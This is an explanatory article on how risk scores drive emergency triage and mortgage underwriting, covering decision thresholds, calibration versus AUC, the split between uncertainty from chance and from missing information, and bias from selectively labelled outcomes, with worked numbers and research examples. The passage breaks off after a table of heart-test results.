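# Calibration and uncertainty in AI-assisted triage, lending and other high-stakes decisions

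## How triage and lending turn a predicted risk into a decision

A risk score is a statistical model's estimate of the probability that a case will have a named outcome within a named period, such as a heart attack within 30 days or a default within two years. Hospitals and lenders use risk scores, or cruder categories in their place, because they must act before they know how things will turn out. An emergency nurse decides which patients go in now and which wait, and a mortgage lender decides whether to lend several hundred thousand dollars. Both have partial information about outcomes that depend partly on chance, and software now does part of the assessment.

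A risk score helps with a triage or lending decision only if it can be taken at face value. The basic test is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the cases scored at 10%, about 10% should have the outcome. How the two decisions work explains why calibration matters so much and why it is not always enough.

### The first minutes of emergency triage

Triage sorts patients quickly on arrival so that those in most danger get care first. American emergency departments received more than 143 million visits in 2018, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), and 94% of the departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from level 1, the most urgent, to level 5.

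The nurse has only the patient's appearance, breathing effort, pulse, skin colour and temperature, whatever the patient can say, and usually a set of vital signs. Blood tests and scans mostly come later. The nurse works through four questions in a fixed order. If the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing or emergency drugs, the nurse assigns level 1 and stops. Otherwise, the nurse assigns level 2 if the patient is likely to deteriorate, is newly confused or lethargic, or is in severe pain or distress. Level 2 includes patients with chest pain that suggests a heart attack and patients on chemotherapy who have a fever.

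For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many types of hospital resource a similar patient typically uses before staff can admit or discharge them. None means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3. A blood count and an electrolyte test count as one resource, since both are laboratory work, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. Finally, the nurse checks vital signs and considers a more urgent level if an adult has a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92%.

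An ESI level contains predictions, though nobody writes down a probability. The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales tie each level to a time by which a doctor should see the patient, but the ESI does not.

Triage nurses commonly make two kinds of error. Under-triage means assigning a patient a less urgent level than the condition warrants, as when a woman whose heart attack causes fatigue and nausea gets level 3 and waits. Over-triage means assigning a more urgent level than the condition warrants, which takes a bed and staff time away from someone else. The Emergency Nurses Association reports that nurses assign the correct level 59% of the time, but the figure comes from research in Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates and may not apply to American departments. It also cites findings that up to 31% of patients with abdominal pain, and 52.1% of those over 80, are under-triaged.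 More experienced nurses tend to under-triage and less experienced ones to over-triage, so experience alone does not solve the problem.

### Underwriting a mortgage

Underwriting is the lender's assessment of whether a borrower will repay. Many American lenders sell their mortgages to Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company, so its rules influence how those lenders underwrite.

The lender starts with the application, which lists the applicant's income, assets and debts and describes the property. The lender also orders a credit report, which records the applicant's past borrowing and payments. A scoring company computes a credit score from that record, and Fannie Mae accepts two brands of score, FICO and VantageScore. The lender can then assess the loan by hand or submit it to Desktop Underwriter (DU), Fannie Mae's automated underwriting system.

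Fannie Mae's *B3-2-03, Risk Factors Evaluated by DU* (2025) describes the factors DU combines, including late payments, the share of available card credit in use, the size of the down payment, the savings left after closing, and the debt-to-income ratio, which is the share of monthly income that goes to debt. Recent credit problems count for more than old ones, so a payment that was 30 days late within the last three months weighs more than one from years ago. Strengths can offset weaknesses. An applicant with a thin file, meaning few loans or a short credit history, is not automatically a high risk, and twelve months of rent payments can help some of these applicants.

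DU returns a recommendation, but the lender decides whether to approve or decline the loan. DU's worst credit-risk rating, "Refer with Caution", means that the risk of serious delinquency is higher than Fannie Mae accepts for DU loans, according to its *Selling Guide* (2019). Under Fannie Mae's *B3-2-01, General Information on DU* (2021), the lender must also verify the data and look for anything the software missed, such as a foreclosure that appears in the credit report but not in DU's findings.

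The credit score plays a smaller part in this than many applicants probably think. Fannie Mae's *B3-5.1-01, General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) sets a minimum of 620 for manually underwritten fixed-rate loans and 640 for adjustable-rate ones, but none for loans that go through DU, which analyses the credit report directly. The score still affects the price, because Fannie Mae adjusts its charges according to it. Lenders can therefore approve an applicant at a higher cost instead of refusing, an option that triage lacks.

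Garcia and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial*, counted more than 526,000 refused home purchase applications in 2024, about one in six. They also found that the refusal rate jumps by 15 to 17 percentage points where the debt-to-income ratio reaches 50%, which is about as close as public data comes to showing a threshold. Higher interest rates can push applicants over that line even if their income and other debts stay the same, because the monthly payment rises. Richardson (2026), in *A Stagnant Mortgage Market*, calculates that a $400,000 loan costs about $2,660 a month at 7% interest and about $1,690 at 3%.

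A lender can also be wrong in two ways. It can lend to someone who defaults or refuse someone who would have repaid, but only the default appears in its records.

### Where the threshold comes from

Triage and lending decisions have the same form. A person or a model uses the known features of a case to estimate the probability, p, of an unknown outcome, and a threshold on p determines which of two actions to take. The threshold can be derived from how bad each kind of error is.

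Take a patient with probability p of a dangerous condition. Making the patient wait costs C_miss if the condition is there, so the expected cost of waiting is p × C_miss. Seeing the patient urgently costs C_false if the condition is absent, so the expected cost of urgency is (1 − p) × C_false. Urgency is the cheaper choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false, which rearranges to p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

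Suppose a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold for urgent care is then 1/(1 + 49), or 2%. If 100 patients each have a 3% risk, making them all wait produces three misses, which are as bad as 147 false alarms, while seeing them all urgently produces only 97 false alarms. If they each have a 1% risk, waiting is better, because it produces one miss, as bad as 49 false alarms, while seeing them all urgently produces 99.

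The same calculation applies to lending, except that the lender acts when the risk is below the threshold. A loan brings a gain with probability 1 − p and a loss with probability p, so the lender should make it when p is below gain/(gain + loss). With $3,000 to gain and $57,000 to lose, the threshold is 3,000/60,000, or 5%. On average, a hundred loans at a 4% risk of default earn $288,000 and lose $228,000, while at 6% they earn $282,000 and lose $342,000. If the lender can earn $6,000 on the loan by charging more, the threshold rises to about 9.5%, provided that the larger payments do not push more borrowers into default.

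In medicine this rule goes back to Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. When B/H is 49, the threshold is the same 2%. They also report that clinicians have made little use of the model, because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones doctors act on. They explain this partly by the model's assumption that probabilities and losses are independent. Where the disease is defined by the event that treatment should prevent, such as a second blood clot, the calculation counts that event twice. The rest of their explanation concerns values. In their version of the model, a patient who gives the harms of treatment twice as much weight as its benefits has a threshold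 twice as high.

Whose losses go into the formula therefore matters as much as the arithmetic. For example, Kline, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Pretest probability assessment derived from attribute matching*, used a formula from Pauker and Kassirer to calculate that further testing does a patient no good when the risk of acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a related emergency of the heart's arteries) is below 2.0%. Yet the review *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* reports that most emergency doctors accept a miss rate of less than 1%, and many want less than 0.5%. If those figures refer to the risk of a patient whom the doctor sends home, they imply that one miss is as bad as 99 or 199 false alarms. The same review mentions that lawsuits over missed cases typically end in payouts above $100,000, so some of that caution may reflect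 the doctor's losses and not the patient's. The lending formula similarly leaves out the applicant's loss from a wrong refusal.

A threshold is set for a particular action, not for a disease or a borrower. Thresholds are much higher for sending someone straight to invasive angiography, in which doctors thread a catheter to the heart. *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* covers thresholds from 5% to 30% in its main results. At 5%, one missed case counts as much as 19 false alarms, and at 30%, as much as a little over two.

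The formula also assumes there is room for everyone above the threshold. If 40 people in the waiting room have a predicted risk above 2% and only ten beds are free, the nurse has to decide who goes first, so how well the score ranks patients by risk becomes important.

### Ranking cases: discrimination and the AUC

Discrimination is how well a score ranks cases with the outcome above cases without it. The usual measure is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it.

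Suppose five patients arrive with chest pain, and two of them are having heart attacks. The model gave those two risks of 30% and 4%, and gave the other three 10%, 3% and 1%. Pairing each heart attack patient with each of the others makes six pairs. The patient at 30% outranks all three of the others, and the patient at 4% outranks two of them, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Ranking patients at random would give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

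Dividing every score by ten leaves their order unchanged, so the AUC is still 0.83. But with a threshold of 2%, the second heart attack patient, now at 0.4%, goes to the waiting room. The AUC does not reflect this error because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Kline and colleagues compared two ways of estimating the 30-day risk of acute coronary syndrome in 7,059 emergency patients. One was an established regression equation, which adds up weighted features. The other found earlier patients with the same profile on eight attributes, including age, sex, race and signs on the electrocardiogram, and reported the share who had the outcome. The AUCs were 0.68 and 0.74 respectively, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. But matching put 1,670 patients below the 2% threshold and the equation only 244, largely because the equation overestimated risk. Its median estimate was 24%,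 while 8.5% of patients had the outcome.

Of the 1,670 patients, 28 went on to have the outcome, and three of those died. If one miss counts as much as 49 false alarms, the 28 misses weigh as much as 1,372 false alarms. Testing the whole group would have meant 1,642 needless work-ups, so the formula favours leaving the group untested. The patients arrived in 2001 and 2002, and the figures are a poor guide to chest pain care today. They show that two scores with modestly different AUCs can differ greatly in what people can do with them.

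### What the machine hands over

Machine assistance reaches the person deciding in several forms, and they leave different amounts of the work to that person.

A displayed score leaves the most to the clinician, who must decide what to do about it. Kline and colleagues' matching program ran on a desktop or handheld computer. The clinician entered the eight attributes and read a percentage. For a 41-year-old woman in their worked example, the program found 439 matching patients, four of whom had had the outcome, and showed 0.9%.

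Software that recommends a triage level has already applied the threshold. KATE, a machine-learning tool at UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts, suggests an ESI level based on the intake form and any existing health record. It can flag, for instance, that a patient with a fever has sickle cell disease and did not mention it. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* reports that the hospital group began piloting the tool in two of its five emergency departments in February 2023 and then extended it to the other three. The nurse makes the final decision, and managers assured the union that nobody would get into trouble for overriding the software. A recommended level is quick to use, but the nurse cannot tell from it whether the case was clear or only just crossed a threshold.

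An automatic decision takes effect without anyone's agreement. DU's recommendation is formally not automatic, because the lender makes the decision. In practice, it is close to automatic for a lender that wants to sell the loan as a DU loan, because a "Refer with Caution" on accurate data rules out that sale even if the underwriter disagrees.

A conversation with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that replies in ordinary prose, is the newest and least defined form of AI-assisted triage. A patient or nurse describes the symptoms and gets advice that may include neither a number nor an urgency level, so the reader has to guess from the wording how certain the advice is.

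Hospitals in 2026 could use all of these, but it is unclear how many do so routinely. Hong, Crowder and colleagues, in *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, reviewed 40 studies from searches that ran to April 2026. Conventional machine learning assigned acuity levels consistently, while generative systems were faster but tended to over-triage. Hong and colleagues describe the integration of such tools into nurses' actual work as poorly defined.

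Mortgage lending is further along, if only because automated underwriting has long been standard there. Lenders have begun to add newer tools alongside DU, which was at version 12.1 in mid-2026, and the two big mortgage buyers, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, now set rules for those tools. Freddie Mac has required lenders to have a framework for governing AI since 3 March 2026, as National Mortgage News reported in *Freddie Mac issues updates mandating AI governance*. Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) also requires lenders to disclose on request which types of AI they use and for what.

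One of those uses is clerical work, in which lenders run language models over loan documents to extract figures, according to a software vendor's account in National Mortgage Professional's *TRUE Releases AI Governance Guide Ahead Of Fannie Mae Deadline*. The vendor sells checks on this process and so has a reason to stress its weaknesses, but the weakness is real. If the model misreads an income on a payslip and nobody catches it, the wrong figure goes into the risk assessment as a fact about the borrower.

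## Where the uncertainty comes from: missing information and chance

Even when all the recorded data are correct, a lender cannot be certain who will default, and a nurse with a full set of vital signs cannot be certain which patients with chest pain are having heart attacks. One reason is partial observability, which means that the person deciding lacks some existing facts that bear on the outcome. A patient may have a blocked artery that no scan has shown yet, or an applicant's employer may already have decided to close the site. Another reason is inherent randomness, the uncertainty that would remain even if the person deciding knew everything knowable at the time. A risk score of 10% combines both kinds of uncertainty, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone how much each contributes.

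### Splitting the uncertainty

Let Y be 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not. Let X be the features on record, and Z the relevant facts missing from it. Someone who knew both X and Z could give the case a probability π(X,Z), or π for short. Someone who knows only X cannot tell apart cases with the same X, even though their values of π may differ. The best single probability to report for all of them is the average of π, called r.

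The uncertainty given X is the variance of Y among those cases. For a yes-or-no outcome the variance is r(1 − r), and it splits exactly:

r(1 − r) = average of π(1 − π) + variance of π

This holds because the average of π(1 − π) is r minus the average of π², and the variance of π is the average of π² minus r². Their sum is r − r², which equals r(1 − r).

The average of π(1 − π) is the uncertainty due to chance, which would remain even for someone who knew both X and Z. The variance of π is the uncertainty due to missing information, and it measures how much the true risks differ among cases with identical records.

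A real model rarely arrives at r exactly. If it gives the group a probability q, the average squared gap between q and the outcome is

average of π(1 − π) + variance of π + (q − r)²

The extra term, (q − r)², is the model's own error. It adds to the other uncertainty because Y − r averages zero across the group, so the cross term averages to zero when we expand the square. More past cases or a better fit can shrink this error, but neither can reduce the uncertainty from chance or missing information while X stays the same.

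### A hundred patients who look alike

Suppose a hundred patients arrive with the same age, symptoms, vital signs and electrocardiogram, and ten of them will have a heart attack.

In a world of equal risks, every patient has a 10% risk and nothing that anyone could measure that day would separate them. Here π is 0.1 throughout, so chance contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and missing information contributes nothing. (Ten heart attacks is then an average, and another hundred patients might have seven or thirteen.)

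Suppose ten of 100 patients are certain to have a heart attack and the other ninety are certain not to, but we can't tell which are which. Each patient's true probability, π, is then 1 for the ten and 0 for the rest, so chance contributes nothing. The variance of π is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², which is again 0.09.

The right probability to report is 10% in both worlds. Reporting 20% instead raises a model's average squared error by 0.01 in both, compared with reporting 10%. Past records do not help tell the worlds apart either, because a hospital that looked up a million earlier patients with these features would find that about a tenth had heart attacks in either world.

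At the 2% threshold worked out earlier, all hundred patients should get urgent care, and ninety of them will turn out not to have needed it. A perfect blood test would spare those ninety in the world of hidden cases, but it would spare nobody in the world of equal risks, because there the patients have no hidden differences for it to detect.

Real tests lie somewhere in between. One might put twenty of the patients at 40% and the other eighty at 2.5%. The variance of π is then 0.0225, so the test removes a quarter of the original 0.09. The remaining 0.0675 may come from chance alone or partly from facts that this test does not detect. The result changes no decisions at a 2% threshold, since 2.5% is still above it. But if the department has only twenty free beds, giving them to the patients at 40% provides beds for an average of eight of the ten patients having heart attacks, compared with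 two if the beds are given out at random. A test's value therefore depends on the threshold and on capacity as well as on how much uncertainty it removes.

### Thin credit files

Nobody can directly measure the information missing from a score without having it, but differences between groups of people give an indirect estimate. In the working paper *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) asked why American credit scores predict default less well for some mortgage applicants than for others.

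Blattner and Nelson obtained the anonymised credit records of 50 million people from TransUnion, a credit bureau, and linked them to property deeds, data on mortgage lenders and a marketing database. They inferred from names and addresses whether each person belonged to a racial or ethnic minority, and they counted people in the bottom quarter of estimated incomes as low-income. Refused applicants have no mortgage to default on, so they looked at whether people fell at least 90 days behind on another debt, such as a car loan or a credit card, within 24 months of applying.

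In tests, the credit score VantageScore 3.0 had an AUC of 0.863 for non-minority applicants and 0.805 for minority applicants, 7% lower. The AUC was 0.868 for higher-income applicants and 0.787 for low-income applicants, 9% lower. The score therefore ranks a randomly chosen low-income defaulter and non-defaulter in the wrong order about 21% of the time, compared with 13% for a higher-income pair.

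Blattner and Nelson divide the errors behind this gap into three kinds, which correspond roughly to the terms in the formula above. Approximation error arises when the scoring model fits a group badly, for instance because the law bars lenders from using race to build it. Data error arises when credit files contain too little information or leave out something useful. Irreducible error is what would remain even with ideal data.

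Approximation error would be the easiest of these to fix, so they tried. They trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, with up to 219 features from the credit report and methods ranging from logistic regression to XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. They also trained separate models for each group, and in another test they reweighted the data so the smaller group counted as much as the larger one. The gap in accuracy barely changed. The separate models relied on similar features in similar ways, so tailoring a model to each group could do little to improve accuracy.

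Differences in what the files contained explained much more of the gap. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The AUC was also lower for applicants with a severe default on file (0.72) than for those with a clean record (0.82). Blattner and Nelson estimate, in what they describe as a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that differences in the thickness of files, the mix of accounts and past defaults account for 46% to 53% of the gap.

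The rest of the gap was mostly among applicants with clean files, whose first default is hard to predict. Adding records of payday loans did not reduce it. Blattner and Nelson think the most likely explanation is irreducible error, because the earnings of minority and low-income workers are more exposed to swings in the economy. But they reached this explanation by elimination, and they acknowledge that other data, such as the flow of money through a bank account, might explain the gap. What they call irreducible error is therefore whatever the data they tried did not explain.

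To estimate the effect of this noise, they modeled a lender who sees a noisy credit score and other noisy information about each applicant, then simulated a score that was as precise for minority applicants as for everyone else. The minority approval rate rose by 8 percentage points, closing about half of the gap with other applicants. Nearly half of the increase came from applicants whom a fully informed lender would have approved from the start. Among low-income applicants, the same change raised approvals by only 0.8 points, partly because a more precise score also prevents some loans that a fully informed lender would refuse. According to the paper's abstract, disparities fall by about half for disadvantaged groups in general, but for approval rates this is true only of minority applicants. The simulation also assumes perfect competition between lenders and relies mainly on refinancing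 loans, and the evidence for the low-income estimates is statistically weaker.

The simulation does not show how to make the scores more precise. Someone refused a loan has fewer chances to build a credit record, so the thin record that led to one refusal can lead to another. In Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021), Blattner suggests that lenders could approve some people with low scores and see who repays, as some financial technology companies already do. The lender's losses on loans that go bad would be the cost of getting the missing information.

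### Why life outcomes resist prediction

The Fragile Families Challenge is a good test of whether people become predictable when their files are rich rather than thin. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to predict six outcomes, including school grades at age 15 and layoffs, using data from a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000.

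The contestants had 12,942 features for each child, ranging from family income to teachers' reports, all collected by age 9. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest used data on 4,242 children. Contestants saw the outcomes of 2,121 of them and got instant feedback on their predictions for another 530. The organisers kept back the outcomes of the remaining 1,591 for the final scoring.

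Salganik and colleagues report that 160 teams built models, and that the best were only slightly better than a simple benchmark. For grades, the best R² on the children held out for testing was 0.19, meaning that the model's squared error was 19% lower than if it had predicted the average grade for every child.

The errors depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on the technique they used, as Salganik and colleagues also found, so a better technique is unlikely to have solved the problem. This does not show that the remaining error was due to chance, because every team had the same features and learned from the same 2,121 cases.

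Some of the same researchers then interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024). They deliberately included many children whose grades the best model had got badly wrong. They divide prediction error into irreducible error, which is the variation in outcomes among people with identical recorded features, and learning error, which is the model's failure to find the average outcome for such people.

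They found three sources of irreducible error. First, some events happened after the last features were collected. A girl they call Bella had a stable childhood until her father died unexpectedly and she began to struggle at school. Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4, but he got 1.75 in the one term when he took his online classes in the basement, where he played video games. Second, some facts could have been collected, but the survey had no questions about them. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because a neighbour and her grandparents looked after her while her mother was involved in illegal activities. Third, some answer options were too coarse. Hennessey described herself as "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option available, although their relationship included physical fights and calls to the police.

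Extra features can reduce irreducible error, but they also increase learning error because the average for each kind of person becomes harder to learn. Even if each of the 12,942 features had only two possible values, there would be more possible combinations than people who have ever lived. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 features and allowed them to interact only in pairs, the model would still have 500,500 parameters to estimate. More cases would reduce learning error but not irreducible error, so "more data" can mean two different remedies, more cases or more features.

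Interviews cannot show how much of the error comes from each source. It is easy to find a reason for bad grades after the fact, although Lundberg and colleagues reduced this risk by not telling the main interviewer the child's grades. They expect better predictions than those for grades when an earlier outcome of the same kind is a good guide to the next one, or when the prediction covers a very short period, such as a day. Lending often meets the first condition, because lenders can see how applicants repaid earlier debts, and triage comes closer to the second. Predictions of defaults and heart attacks may therefore be better than predictions of teenagers' grades, though a mortgage lasts long enough for many cases like Bella's.

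### The dispute over "aleatoric" and "epistemic"

The survey did not record Lola's helpful neighbour, so Lundberg and colleagues count the neighbour as a source of irreducible error. Blattner and Nelson would call this omission data error, because they reserve "irreducible" for what the best possible data would still leave unexplained. Machine learning researchers have a similar disagreement about the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is usually defined as irreducible, and epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. In medicine, Scott, Doust and colleagues (2023) define the terms differently in *Coping with uncertainty in clinical practice*. They use "epistemic" for gaps in the scientific evidence and "aleatory" for the difficulty of predicting how a treatment will affect one patient even when the evidence is good.

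Hardly any uncertainty is irreducible in every sense. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the example of a coin toss, which most people would consider pure chance. Someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict the result better than by guessing, so for that person some of the uncertainty would be epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that collecting more cases with the same features does not reduce aleatoric uncertainty, but measuring additional features can. In the notation above, moving a fact from Z to X makes missing information available and can reduce r(1 − r), so that quantity is irreducible only for a given X.

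Researchers also disagree about error that comes from the choice of model. Suppose the risk of default rises along a curve as debts grow, and an analyst fits a straight line. *Position* (2025), a paper about uncertainty in AI agents, describes two schools of thought about the error that remains with the best straight line. One school calls all of it aleatoric, since no straight line could do better. The other says part of it is not aleatoric, because a curve would remove that part. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that the literature on engineering reliability had already recognised that what counts as aleatoric depends on the model.

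*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) goes further and calls the distinction "a modeling decision about where to stop refining, not a property of the world". This seems right about the labels, but it can make the distinction sound more arbitrary than it is. Analysts choose which features count as X, but once they have chosen, whether a given blood test would separate the hundred patients is a fact about those patients. The same paper adds a third category, ontological uncertainty, for doubt about whether the analyst has the right variables and categories. A lender whose records all come from years of rising house prices has this kind of uncertainty about what would happen if prices fell.

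Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the standard mathematical measure of epistemic uncertainty can conflict with the usual definition, which is uncertainty that more training data would reduce. In the example, a hidden coin has landed on 0 or 1. Every training case has X = 0, and its outcome is a separate fair coin flip unrelated to the hidden coin. The case to predict has X = 1, where the outcome always equals the hidden coin. The best prediction is 50%. Someone who knew the hidden coin would have no uncertainty, so the standard measure classes all of the uncertainty as epistemic. Yet a million more training cases would not reduce it, so by the usual definition it cannot be epistemic. A single observation at X = 1 would remove it completely.

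Young concludes that "reducible" has no meaning until we say what kind of data we may collect. Young proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and uncertainty that only a different kind of data would reduce. Young acknowledges that earlier critics had made the conceptual point, but claims credit for the proof and the mathematics that follows from it.

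A common way for software to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several neural networks and measure how much they disagree. Young shows that this disagreement can fall almost to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays the same. The experiments use artificial problems, but the same thing could happen in a hospital. Ten models trained well on the records of earlier patients like our hundred would all give 10%. Their agreement would be good evidence that 10% is the right average, but no evidence about whether a blood test would help.

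### A blood test and a job loss

The unperformed blood test is the easier case to classify. Damaged heart muscle releases a protein called troponin, which doctors can measure in a blood sample. When a patient with chest pain reaches the triage desk, the troponin may already be in the blood, but nobody has looked. For a model limited to what the nurse can record at the desk, this uncertainty is irreducible. For a doctor who can order the test, it is not. More triage records would not help, while one sample from this patient might, which is close to Young's third category. (The match is not exact, because Young's hidden coin is a single fact behind all the data and each patient has a heart of their own.)

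Testing does not remove all uncertainty. Scott and colleagues cite research on 592 patients who came to an American emergency department with acute breathlessness. Almost a third still had no diagnosis after a full standard work-up. Some of them may have had conditions that the standard tests do not detect, so this proportion is not a measure of chance. A score that predicts heart attacks within 30 days also covers events that have not begun when the patient arrives, and a blood sample taken on arrival predicts those less reliably.

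A future job loss is harder to classify as missing information or chance. Suppose a borrower loses her job fourteen months after taking out a mortgage and then defaults. If her employer had already decided to close the site when she signed, the lender lacked information that existed. If she lost the job in a recession that nobody could have foreseen, no amount of checking would have helped, and the loss was chance as of the day of the decision. Many cases fall between the two. People in unstable industries lose their jobs more often, so a lender who records the industry can include that in the risk, but still can't tell which of them will lose their jobs.

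Whether uncertainty counts as chance or missing information also depends on which features a model may use. Blattner and Nelson point out that credit scores leave out income for regulatory reasons, while lenders assess it separately when they check whether an applicant can afford the payments. Unsteady pay therefore adds to the variation that a credit score leaves unexplained, but an underwriter can see it in the borrower's payslips. To classify a borrower's job loss as chance or missing information, a reader needs the date of the prediction and the list of permitted features as well as the risk score.

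The two kinds of uncertainty also call for different responses. A nurse who suspects that a group of patients rated at 10% risk includes a few certain cases can ask for a test. A lender can similarly ask for bank statements or a record of rent payments. No document will reveal an unforeseeable recession, so the lender can only charge for that risk, lend less, or check that the borrower has enough savings to keep paying for a while without a job.

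## Outcomes nobody sees: untested patients and refused applicants

To calculate what fraction of patients with a certain record had heart attacks, a hospital needs to know what happened to all of them, and usually it doesn't. Doctors test some patients for a blocked artery and send others home untested. A lender sees repayments only on the loans it makes. Such data have selective labels, meaning that outcomes are recorded only for cases that received one of the possible decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) credits the term to a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, whose main example was bail. If a court detains a defendant until trial, nobody learns what that person would have done if released.

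Missing outcomes cause harm mainly when they differ from the recorded ones. They often do, because whoever decided on the test or loan acted on facts that the model lacks.

### How a calibrated score can mislead

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive with identical records. Two hundred of them look grey and sweaty, which doctors notice but don't write down. Of those 200, 30% have a blocked artery, compared with 2% of the other 800. Doctors test 150 of the sweaty patients and 50 of the others. They find 45 blockages in the first group and one in the second, so 23% of the tests are positive.

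Because the patients' records are identical, a model trained on the tested patients gives everyone a 23% risk. This score is perfectly calibrated on tested patients, and will stay so next year if doctors keep choosing whom to test in the same way. But 30 of the 800 untested patients (3.75%) have blockages, whereas a 23% risk would mean 184.

When a model lacks a relevant fact, its average risk estimate is usually still right, but it hides how much the true risks vary around that average. Here the average is wrong for untested patients, because the missing fact also determined who was tested. Data from more tested patients would narrow the uncertainty around the model's 23% estimate without correcting this error.

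Whether the score is too high or too low depends on whom the earlier decision selected. Doctors test the patients who look worse than their records suggest, so a model trained on the results overestimates risk for everyone else. Lending produces the opposite error, because lenders approve the applicants who look better than their records suggest. If an underwriter approves applicants with a poor credit record only when they have a steady employer, and 4% of them default, a model that uses only the credit record will predict 4% for every applicant with that record. It would then approve all of them at a 5% threshold, including those with unsteady pay, who might have defaulted at 12%.

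The problem disappears if two assumptions hold. Among people with the same record, the choice must be unrelated to their risk, for instance because it depended on whether the laboratory was open. Some people of every kind must also have received the decision that reveals the outcome. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers about a model's performance under these assumptions. Where the decision-maker saw more than the record, it obtains only partial answers, and only for a specific way of counting losses. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail even when the decision-maker saw nothing beyond the record. If doctors never test a certain kind of patient, for example, a correction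 that gives more weight to rare cases has no cases to weight. They suggest using the consistency of experts' judgments to fill in some of the missing outcomes, which helps only to the extent that the experts are right.

### Testing for heart attacks at one hospital

The size of the error in practice is hard to measure because the outcomes needed to measure it are missing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, came close using records of 246,265 emergency visits to a large, highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* later published a revised version.

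Mullainathan and Obermeyer wanted to know whether doctors were testing the right patients for a new blockage in the arteries of the heart. Doctors tested for one at 2.9% of visits. Some patients had a stress test, which monitors the heart while exercise or a drug makes it work harder. Others went straight to catheterization, an invasive procedure in which a cardiologist can find a blockage and open it with a metal tube called a stent. Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted a test as positive if the patient then had a stent or bypass surgery, as 14.6% of tested patients did.

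They trained a model on three quarters of the patients to predict which of those tested would have a positive result. It used 16,405 facts known when the patient reached the triage desk, such as past diagnoses, earlier laboratory results and the main symptom. It also used a second set of predictions, about later heart trouble among untested patients. The model ranked the tested patients in the remaining quarter well. Tests were positive for 1% of the tenth with the lowest scores and 55% of the tenth with the highest.

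Doctors had found 266 positive cases in that quarter of the data. If the scores were right for everyone, testing the untested patients with high scores would have found another 2,738. That would mean doctors were missing about nine in ten treatable blockages, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer consider implausible.

Doctors deciding whom to test used the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, which the model lacked. Mullainathan and Obermeyer had left it out because doctors order it only for some patients, after they arrive. The 2021 appendix to *Diagnosing Physician Error* compares patients with the same predicted risk. Among them, a warning sign in the tracing called ST elevation raised the chance that doctors would order a test by 7 percentage points and the chance that the test would be positive by 25 points, so the ECG gave doctors useful information that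 the model didn't have.

They then trained a neural network on the ECG tracings themselves. Predicted risk fell for 97.5% of the patients who had an ECG and for all of the highest-risk untested patients. The drop can't all be credited to the ECG, because the network also had a variable for whether doctors had tested the patient, and for untested patients it learned to predict later heart trouble, a rarer outcome than a positive test. The comparison of patients with and without ST elevation is cleaner evidence, though it doesn't measure how far the scores were off.

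### Judging doctors without trusting the score

Because the score was unreliable for untested patients, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used it only to sort patients into groups, then judged the doctors by what happened to each group.

This is fairly simple for tested patients, because their results are on record. The table below divides the tested patients into five equal groups by predicted risk. The last column covers everyone whose score fell in the same range, whether or not doctors tested them.

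| Predicted risk | Tests that were positive | Cost per life-year saved | Share of patients tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1% | $1,352,000 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $319,000 | 1.7% |
| Middle | 7.0% | $192,000 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,000 | 8.8% |
| Highest | 42.9% | $46,000 | 38.3% |

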